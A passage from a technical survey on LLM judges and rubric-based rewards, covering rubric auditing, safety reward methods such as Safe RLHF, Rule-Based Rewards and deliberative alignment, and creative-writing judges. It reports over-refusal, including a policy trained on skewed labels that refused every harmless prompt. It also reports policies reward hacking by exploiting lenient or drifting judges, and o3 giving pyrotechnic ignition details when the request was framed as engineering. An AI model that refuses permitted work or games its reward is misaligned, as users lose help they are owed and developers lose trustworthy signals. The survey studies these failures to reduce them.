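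Duplicate criteria still do harm by reducing the relative weight of the others. Suppose a rubric has equally weighted criteria for warmth, empathy and accuracy, and the first two nearly always get the same verdict. Tone then counts twice as much as accuracy. Shen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which they can estimate without preference labels. If warmth and empathy have a correlation of 0.9, and all three criteria have equal variance, warmth and empathy get weights of 0.73 each, against 1 for accuracy. Together they still count 1.45 times as much as accuracy, so the correction removes only about half of the excess.

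| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric from sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| After splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| The same, with weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| The same, with weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

An ordinary rubric based on sample responses helped on JudgeBench's difficult problems but made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting human votes. Only the refined rubrics improved results on both tasks, mostly through splitting and filtering. Corrected weights scored about one point higher than the model's own weights, a difference of only three of JudgeBench's 350 pairs.

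The filter against weaker models is a crude guide to quality. It relies on GPT-4o's responses being better, so it could discard a criterion that rewards plain prose if the weaker model writes more plainly.

Sample responses also can't show what they all lack. If all eight replies about the headache leave out the ambulance, comparing them won't suggest a criterion for it. Liu and Wang therefore have ReVeR write criteria from the instruction alone, after reasoning about what the user needs and how a response could seem relevant but still fail. This approach failed badly with GPT-4o, but ReVeR learned it from a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They trained ReVeR only on the 73.2% of cases where the resulting scores agreed with a human or model preference label. With 4 billion parameters, ReVeR was more accurate on average than pairwise rubric judges twice its size. The contrast with GPT-4o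 suggests that the quality of the reasoning behind a rubric may matter more than whether its writer sees sample responses.

Agreement with preference labels doesn't fully test a rubric. When Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to make ReVeR's rubrics better at picking the preferred response, accuracy rose but the rubrics became less like those written by experts.

### Criteria that shift to fit the answer

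A judge that writes its criteria after reading a response can adjust them to suit that response. For example, it might prioritize vivid language when scoring a lyrical story and economy when scoring a plain one, and give both a 9. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* calls this principle drift. During training, it lets a policy earn a high score with a flashy or evasive answer because the judge fits its criteria to that answer. Pairwise judges are less prone to this because they apply the same criteria to both responses, but they can still choose criteria that justify a first impression.

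The solution is to write the criteria before the judge sees any response. IP-GRM, a 16-billion-parameter judge, generates principles from the question alone, then scores each response against them. All the rollouts for a prompt share one set of principles, which makes their scores comparable and saves computation, since a group of 16 needs one set instead of 16. The researchers report steadier training, less reward hacking, and better results in creative writing, safety and reasoning.

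Fixed criteria can be unfair to a response that nobody anticipated. A rubric that requires dialogue between two characters would penalize an excellent story told through their unanswered letters. ReVeR's instructions address this by allowing only criteria that very different good responses could all meet.

A judge can also apply a fixed criterion carelessly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge on its verdict for each criterion as well as on its final choice. The judge can mark a criterion as a tie, so it isn't forced to choose when there is no difference.

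### Quality that no list captures

A story can meet twenty sensible criteria and still be dull. If the rubric adds a criterion that the story must not be dull, the judge still has to decide whether the story is good without a rule for doing so.

Part of the difficulty is that a weighted sum of separate criteria can't represent how they interact. Suppose a mystery is better with both a twist and clues that prepare for it than with neither, but worse with only one of them, because a twist without clues feels arbitrary and clues without a twist lead nowhere. The twist and the clues would each need a negative weight, but the two weights would have to add up to a positive number, which is impossible. A rubric writer can fix this case with a single criterion for a well-prepared twist. But good fiction depends on many such combinations, and applying each combined criterion takes more of the overall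 judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace.

The usual fix is to show the judge the rubric but ask for an overall verdict, as Gunjal and colleagues' best version did. Motwani and colleagues found that comparing whole short stories also helps. Both methods let the judge respond to qualities the rubric doesn't list, though neither result shows that it recognized originality or depth.

### Auditing a rubric

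A judge's verdict can change with the rubric, so a rubric can be tested like any measuring instrument. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits general rubrics from six methods, including its own, on four preference datasets labeled by humans or models. In its example of a bad measurement, a customer-service reply invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. A judge told to reward replies that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may give the reply a high score because it is fluent.

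| Axis | What the audit tests | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Structural adequacy | Whether each criterion has five properties, such as measuring only one behavior | 4.45 of 5 (PReMISE) |
| Reliability | Whether different judges agree, and whether reruns or rewording change the scores | Agreement of 0.58 between judges (AgentEval) |
| Preference fit | Whether the rubric helps a judge predict which response people preferred | 68.7% accuracy (Auto-Rubric) |
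| Adversarial robustness | How often a response earns a high score while violating a criterion's purpose | 30% of attempts (Auto-Rubric) |

The agreement figure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers who analyze texts by hand usually want at least 0.67, so judges still disagreed a good deal even with the best rubric. For the last axis, one model reads a criterion and writes a response meant to exploit it. If the judge gives that response a high score, another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response violates the criterion's purpose.

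No method was best on every axis, and high agreement didn't guarantee robustness, since judges can all fall for the same trick.

Roy and colleagues then repaired their own rubrics in two ways. They first dropped criteria that often distinguished between responses but didn't favor the one people chose. Length is a typical example. Two responses usually differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Dropping these criteria raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, about the same as Auto-Rubric's.

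The other repair rewrote criteria that had let bad responses through, for example by capping the score of a reply that invents facts. The researchers accepted a change only if it made the criterion harder to exploit without greatly reducing agreement between judges. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Attacks on Auto-Rubric succeeded less often, 30% of the time. A fixed rubric that fails against a third of deliberate attacks gives a policy plenty to exploit over thousands of training steps.

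## Judging safety

Companies that run chatbots write rules about what their models may say, so safety was one of the first areas where developers turned written criteria into rewards. Those rules are hard to apply because whether a reply is acceptable can depend on the rest of the conversation. For example, a chatbot might explain that thieves mostly choose cars they can start quickly, such as older models without an immobilizer or cars with the key left inside. It should give that reply to a car owner who wants to avoid theft, but not to someone who began the conversation by announcing a plan to steal a neighbor's car.

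### What the verdict depends on

A judge needs the whole conversation and the rules to assess the reply about car thieves, because the same reply can be acceptable in one case and not in the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy that allows broad overviews of commonly known criminal tactics. Once a user expresses a clear intent to do harm, the policy requires a polite refusal, even for information it would otherwise allow. OpenAI's earlier policy called for refusing any request that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing, so a judge applying it might reject the overview whatever the user's intent.

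The apparent purpose of a request matters too, but it can be a poor guide, because dangerous details are no less dangerous when the request is worded politely. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was blunter.

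OpenAI's newer policy therefore focuses on whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action ("meaningful facilitation"). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar standard. Its judge scores replies from 0 to 100 for how much practical help they give towards a harmful goal. Working code or step-by-step instructions count as harmful even with a disclaimer or fictional frame, but mentioning a harmful topic isn't enough for a high score. To apply this standard, a judge has to estimate what the user could easily have found elsewhere, and the conversation doesn't contain that information.

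The judge needs more context when the model acts as an agent, because the model may do harm in an earlier step and still end with a harmless message. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that reads the record of an agent's work. Under these instructions, a user's consent doesn't prove that an action is safe, and a precaution taken after an unsafe action doesn't erase the attempt.

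A safety judge can err by approving a harmful reply or by rewarding the refusal of a harmless request, called over-refusal. The main designs differ largely in how they balance these two errors.

### Labels from written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harm with labels from a language model, while people still compared replies for helpfulness. To label harmlessness, a model was given two replies and a written principle, and chose between the replies in a multiple-choice format. A scalar reward model then learned from both sets of labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

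Using several principles made the reward model notably more robust than using a single principle for every label, though the researchers describe this finding as qualitative. The method made harm labels cheap and put the principles in writing. But Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. And a company that changes a principle must produce new labels and retrain the judge.

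### Separate scores for help and harm

A rater who can give only one preference label has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer, and one reply answers fully while another refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer is more helpful, but the refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

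A reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies, learned from the harm rankings and the safety labels together:

$$L_C = -\log \sigma(C_{\text{worse}} - C_{\text{better}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{worse}} C_{\text{worse}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{better}} C_{\text{better}})$$

Here "worse" means more harmful, and $s$ is +1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. As in any Bradley–Terry model, the ranking term alone does not determine the zero point. The two label terms make zero the border between safe and unsafe. If both replies are safe and have costs of −1 and −3, the loss is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.49. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13 but raises the total to 4.49, because both safe replies are now on the unsafe side of zero.

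With a meaningful zero, Dai and colleagues could set a limit on harm:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its replies, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In training, the policy maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$, and the weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit. Take a reply with reward 3 and cost 2, and another with reward 1 and cost −1. Ignoring $d$, which affects both equally, they score 2 and 1.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the more harmful reply wins. When $\lambda$ is 1, they score 1 and 2, and the safer reply wins.

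Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and human evaluators found the result more helpful and less harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset with the same two kinds of ranking, also reports lower cost scores after Safe RLHF, but this is weaker evidence because the training aimed to lower those scores. Helpfulness scores in the dataset had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which supports judging helpfulness and safety separately.

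The limit applies to the average cost, so many mild replies can offset a terrible one. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the policy meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every reply, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Later methods address parts of the problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

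### True-or-false propositions

Rule-Based Rewards, a method from Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, breaks a safety policy into 21 propositions, which are small statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology" or "uses threatening language". A grader language model estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true. The method also assigns each request a response type, because a request for malware needs a different reply from a message about self-harm.

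The total reward adds the weighted propositions to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader and $w_i$ is its weight. Some $\phi_i$ combine several propositions, for example into the probability that the reply is ideal. Suppose someone wants to get into a neighbor's email account. The policy calls for a brief refusal, and the example below uses invented weights of 2 for declining, −2 for lecturing and −1 for offering other help.

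| Reply | Declines | Lectures | Offers other help | Rule-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.93 |
| "I can't help with that. Spying on people is shameful." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. If you're locked out of your own account, I can explain how to recover it." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

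The offer of help lowers the score by nearly a point because Mu and colleagues' rules for this type of request penalize anything beyond a brief refusal. Many users would probably prefer the reply with the offer. If the weight on offering help were 1 instead of −1, that reply would score 2.86 and the bare refusal 1.95. The grader's probabilities would be the same, so the change comes entirely from the policy.

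Mu and colleagues fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four replies of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with forbidden content. The fitting procedure minimizes a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better}))$, which is zero only when the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the bare refusal 0.2 and the refusal with an offer 0.9. With the original weights, the totals are 2.13 and 1.84. This order matches the policy, but the gap is only 0.29, so the loss is 0.71 and the fitting will widen the gap. Because there are so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

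The researchers then compared three large models of about GPT-4's size. Members of the team who knew the policy well rated the replies without seeing which model wrote them:

| Training data or reward | Replies without unsafe content (%) | Safe requests answered (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

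Rule-based rewards score highest on F1, which here combines the other two columns and gives both errors similar importance, though many people would weight them differently. If the two rates applied to equal numbers of requests, the model trained on human labels would be the better choice for anyone who thinks an unsafe reply is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. But the rules needed much less human work, with only 518 labeled replies used to tune the grader's prompts.

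The rules also let OpenAI correct raters' existing habits. In one experiment, when judging replies to messages about self-harm, some raters favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. The rules for such messages require an empathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help, and rank replies without specific resources higher.

### Judges that read the policy

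Someone has to write and test a grading prompt for every proposition, but a judge that reasons well enough can read the policy instead. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this approach, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. For each safety-related prompt, a model received the relevant part of the policy and reasoned about it before answering. A judge with access to the same policy filtered these answers. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model to imitate the reasoning and answers, so that it would recall the rules by itself.

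The same judge supplied a reward during reinforcement learning. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply, a conventional reward model computes $r(x, y)$, while this judge computes

$$r = J(x, y, \text{spec}_x)$$

where $\text{spec}_x$ is the policy text for that kind of prompt. A developer can edit the text without collecting new preference labels, although the trained policy will still need more training to learn the change.

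OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreak prompts and answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Improvement on both suggests that o1 wasn't just more or less likely to refuse in general. But o1 could also reason before answering and GPT-4o couldn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, calls the method a good way to teach a model a fixed set of rules, but worries that the model judges its own outputs during training. If the starting model misunderstands a rule or has a bad goal, its judgments could reinforce the fault. OpenAI compares the results with human evaluations afterwards, which should catch the mistakes people can recognize, so the worry applies mainly to mistakes they would miss.

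With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed what the judge rewards. Deliberative alignment had taught models to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues' method, called safe-completions, scores a reply for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An offer of safe alternatives now counts as help. For the neighbor's email account, a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a refusal that offers account recovery 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and working instructions 1 × 0 = 0. But multiplying the scores doesn't always rank the safer reply higher. A slightly unsafe reply with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ would score 0.63, more than the refusal that offers account recovery.

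Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe-completions was safer than the other on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, it also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice or alternatives a higher one.

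Outside reviewers provide more independent support for the result because they used their own judgment and didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures were also milder, as reviewers rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe.

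The same pattern appeared when Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on questions related to biological weapons. Among replies labeled unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't all be due to the reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals to replies with explanations and safe alternatives.

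### Classifiers for any written policy

The judges described so far were used to train one company's models. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two reasoning models that anyone can download and use to check text against a policy. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the person running the model supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds. A forum for crime writers and a homework app for children could therefore use the same judge with different rules.

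OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with its internal judge, Safety Reasoner, and with models that had no special training for the task. In the hardest test, the judge received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict for every policy.

| Model | All policies right (%) | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (%) | F1 on ToxicChat (%) |
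|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A judge that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time, so a score of 46.3% is better than it looks. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b started from gpt-oss-120b, so its gain over that model shows that training on policies helped. The gain was much smaller on the two public tests.

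OpenAI found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than reasoning models on complex risks. The reasoning models seem most useful when a policy is new or changes often, before anyone has collected that many labels. Their written reasoning can also contain invented rules, so moderators should check it against the policy. The models also need a lot of computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some recent launches. To limit this use, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

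The judge in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) states in one sentence which rule it applied, then gives its score. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a small safety judge with GRPO in much the same way as J1 and RM-R1. *DACE* (2026) gives its training judge different instructions for harmless prompts, so the judge scores helpfulness and counts a refusal as an error rather than rewarding it as safe.

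### Over-refusal

Without a check on harmless prompts, a policy can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. This happened in Mu and colleagues' first attempt to train on human safety labels. Their raters had compared four replies to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as bad. Across the data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy then refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

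Safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues fixed the imbalance by adding bad refusals to the harmless prompts. The corrected model, shown in the table above, answered 84.7% of safe requests, but it still apologized and declined when asked how best to steal a base in baseball.

XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, consists largely of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The corrected model answered 95.5% of the XSTest questions that Mu and colleagues used, and the model with rule-based rewards answered 99.5%. On the researchers' own harmless prompts, the rates were 84.4% and 95.0%. A policy that scores well on XSTest may therefore only have stopped reacting to alarming words, and could still refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

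### How rare harm affects the error rate

Even an accurate judge will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

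Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are right. If the model refuses every flagged request, it refuses more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. For half the flags to be right, the judge would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same judge would look excellent on a test where half the requests are harmful, because 99% of its flags would be right. Developers often use balanced data for good reasons. Mu and colleagues trained a policy on equal numbers of prompts it should refuse and prompts it should answer, which gave it plenty of practice on both. But a judge's precision on balanced data is a poor estimate of its precision on ordinary traffic. F1 scores have the same weakness because they are calculated from precision and recall.

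A second judge can remove many of the false flags. If it is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors, and reviews the 1,094 flags, it will confirm the flags on about 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags will be right. However, the pair will catch 90% of harmful requests instead of 95%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as the experiments with ensembles showed.

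### Agreement with people

People and judges agree well on narrow questions about safety. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether replies gave operationally useful harmful content. The model's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its reliability was about the same across different forms of request, including requests in Chinese. A program that looked for set phrases labeled fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

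That agreement is much closer than the agreement between experts and crowd raters in the DICES data, where raters judged whether a conversation was unsafe for any reason. Groups of raters in that data also differed from one another. The precise wording of the question probably explains part of the gap, but Mu and colleagues found large differences in accuracy even between narrow questions. Their largest grader matched researchers' labels 99.6% of the time on whether a reply was threatening, but 82.9% on whether it fully complied with the request. Averaged over all propositions, accuracy was 93.6% for the largest grader and 43.8% for the smallest. These figures may be slightly high, since the researchers used the same labeled set to tune the grader's prompts.

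The style of a reply also affects agreement between judges. Mu and colleagues had three automatic judges assess replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real users. For the model trained only on helpfulness, the judges rated 69%, 74% and 86% of replies safe. For the model trained on human safety labels, all three rated between 98.8% and 99.8% safe. The second model refused most of these prompts, and a plain refusal is easy for any judge to recognize. Judges can therefore seem to agree closely on a cautious model but disagree about one that gives partial answers, which safe-completions encourages.

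Some judges take shortcuts based on style. The system in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) labels short replies safe if they contain words such as "sorry" or "cannot", before its more careful stages begin. This saves computation and is usually right, but a short reply can contain an apology and still give the dangerous fact.

A new policy can make old labels wrong even if every rater followed the instructions. For example, a refusal with an offer of help was flawed under the 2024 rules for hard refusals but good under safe-completions. Mu and colleagues tested this kind of change by adding rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The refusal rate of the resulting model on harmless requests was about 10 percentage points lower, and the model was somewhat safer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited its judge against Claude Opus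 4.8's scores for 820 replies. A developer could have the replies rescored quickly after a policy change. But if both models misread the policy in the same way, comparing their scores won't reveal the error, so people still need to label some fresh cases.

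## Judging creative writing

No written definition can settle what makes a story good, whereas a company can write down what it counts as an unsafe reply and train a judge on that text.

The qualities are also hard to judge from a single passage. Voice depends on the narrator, so "adverse meteorological conditions" would suit a coastguard's report but not a story told by the lighthouse keeper's eight-year-old daughter. Originality depends on other stories, which the judge usually doesn't see. A ghost in the lamp room may seem original to a judge that reads one story at a time, even if the policy has put the same ghost in its last fifty stories. Coherence depends on earlier events, which the judge has to remember. If the keeper loses a hand in the first chapter, tying a knot with both hands in the ninth is a contradiction, and judges miss more of these as stories get longer.

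Training a judge also means choosing whose taste it should learn. Readers vote for what they enjoyed. Hired raters follow someone else's instructions and may lean towards familiar text (the typicality bias). Professional writers notice flaws in craft that many readers wouldn't mind. Evidence on how much experts agree is mixed. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) cites psychological research from 1982 in which experts largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose, while *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) cites recent studies that found low agreement.

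### Readers' votes

The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts has readers' verdicts in bulk. Someone posts a prompt, other people reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality, though, because a story that appears an hour after the prompt has more time to collect votes than one that appears the next day. Fein and colleagues corrected for this and other distortions:

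- They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.
- They paired two stories only if the votes differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes had appeared later, so that extra time couldn't explain its lead.
- The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The corrections mattered more than the number of pairs. A small judge trained on much larger sets levelled off at 65% accuracy without the timing rule and at 70% without the length correction. Without the length correction, it mostly picked the longer story.

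Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best untrained judge and agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 reached 71% and 70%, while open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 58% and 60%. Judges trained on the Reddit pairs did better. A scalar judge with 8 billion parameters reached 78%, as did a generative judge that answered only "A" or "B". The untrained judges are old by now, so a current model might well match the trained ones.

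One test prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the "microphone" and pours out shampoo. In the losing one, God and Satan turn out to be fighting inside an asylum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves and found that winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers felt dry or were hard to follow. They also fitted a simple model to 32 automatically extracted features, and it predicted the winner in 61% of held-out pairs. Witty dialogue and a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts counted in a story's favor, while long explanations of an invented world counted against it.

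These are recognizable literary qualities, but one would also expect them to do well on a forum where the average story has 550 words. Training on these votes does not teach a judge to assess a slow opening that pays off two hundred pages later. The 2025 *LitBench* preprint adds that Reddit's users are reportedly more male and more educated than the general population, so the votes reflect a particular readership.

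The researchers also tested the trained scalar judge on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst of each set, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. They chose the judge's top pick 56.4% of the time. The preprint gives 57% for the top pick and 41% for the other story, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be about the easiest comparison for the judge. Single raters are noisier than Reddit's vote totals, and 64 stories by the same models may not differ much. But a policy in training also produces groups of similar stories, which the judge would have to tell apart.

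### Whether written reasoning helps

Judges of mathematics improve when they reason before giving a verdict, so Fein and colleagues trained generative judges to do the same for stories by having them imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. Their accuracy was 72%, lower than that of judges that gave only a letter as their verdict.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, seem to have found the opposite. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, from fantasy and poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered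 the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner. The abstract reports 52.7% for scalar judges and 81.8% for judges that reason first. The full results are much less tidy:

| Judge | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, built on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1, built on a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | 62.5 | 62.6 |
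| The same kind of RM-R1 (7 billion) | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, an untrained judge without built-in reasoning | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI's o3, an untrained judge with built-in reasoning | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Average of four scalar judges | 52.3 | 53.1 |

The 81.8% score comes from one judge in one language. Another RM-R1 judge of the same size also reasons before giving its verdict but scored 25 points lower in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. Among the 14 untrained judges, the models with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage, which broadly agrees with LitBench's findings.

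The comparison with scalar judges is also poorly controlled. The four scalar judges had different training data from RM-R1, and one, AceMath, is designed to score mathematics. AceMath's English results match those of the largest Skywork judge in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the table. LitBench tests this question better because Fein and colleagues trained judges on the same stories with and without explanations.

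However, LitBench tested only one way of training judges to reason. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the Reddit votes on 70% of pairs, and judges trained to imitate its explanations reached 72%. Perhaps they learned its preferences along with its way of reasoning. RM-R1 also starts by training on other models' reasoning, but then uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

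How the labels were made may matter too. Ying and colleagues' annotators had eight hours of training with a written scale, and a judge can work through similar criteria step by step. Reddit's readers had no scale, and it is hard to work out by argument whether the shampoo joke is funny. Reasoning about it may lead a judge to abandon an accurate first impression.

*Rewarding Creativity* helps to separate these explanations. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, had professional screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an explanation and a verdict for each pair, once in each order. The researchers kept an explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400. Their judge first imitated these, then went through GRPO on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs where several language models agreed. On 500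 new pairs labeled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter versions scored as follows:

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters (%) |
|---|---|
| Scalar judge | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained | 62.0 |
| Reasoning judge after imitation | 63.1 |
| Reasoning judge after imitation and GRPO | 68.3 |

Reasoning clearly helped here, even before reinforcement learning. Filtering out explanations with the wrong verdict may be part of the reason. The amount of human data probably matters too. A scalar judge has to learn taste almost entirely from its labels, and at 54.1%, this one seems to have learned very little. A reasoning judge can also draw on what its language model has already learned about plots and characters. With the 43,827 pairs in LitBench, a scalar judge could learn the forum's taste directly, and borrowed explanations may only have hurt. Training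 both kinds of judge on increasingly large portions of one dataset would test whether the amount of data explains the difference.

Some other findings from WritingPreferenceBench should also be read with caution. Ying and colleagues describe judges as wildly unstable across genres, with accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every score is a multiple of one eleventh. That suggests the genre has only 11 pairs, so a single pair would change a score by about 9 percentage points. The pairs also can't all be closely matched in length, because the lengths of the winning English texts vary about three times as much as those of the losing ones.

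### Coherence and story structure

Li and colleagues made coherence easier to judge by giving the judge background material along with the story. Each task includes character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, and the policy writes the continuation. If a profile says that a character never learned to read, the judge can catch a scene in which he reads a letter. The story excerpts in the policy's training data are at most 2,000 characters long, so this approach tests whether a short scene fits its background but does little to test whether a plot holds together over a whole novel.

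The judge was still useful for training. Li and colleagues used it to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, then had people compare stories for 300 new prompts. The trained model won 72.4% of comparisons with its earlier version and lost 17.5%. It won 59.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% against a model trained the same way with the scalar judge, so the better judge accounts for part of the gain.

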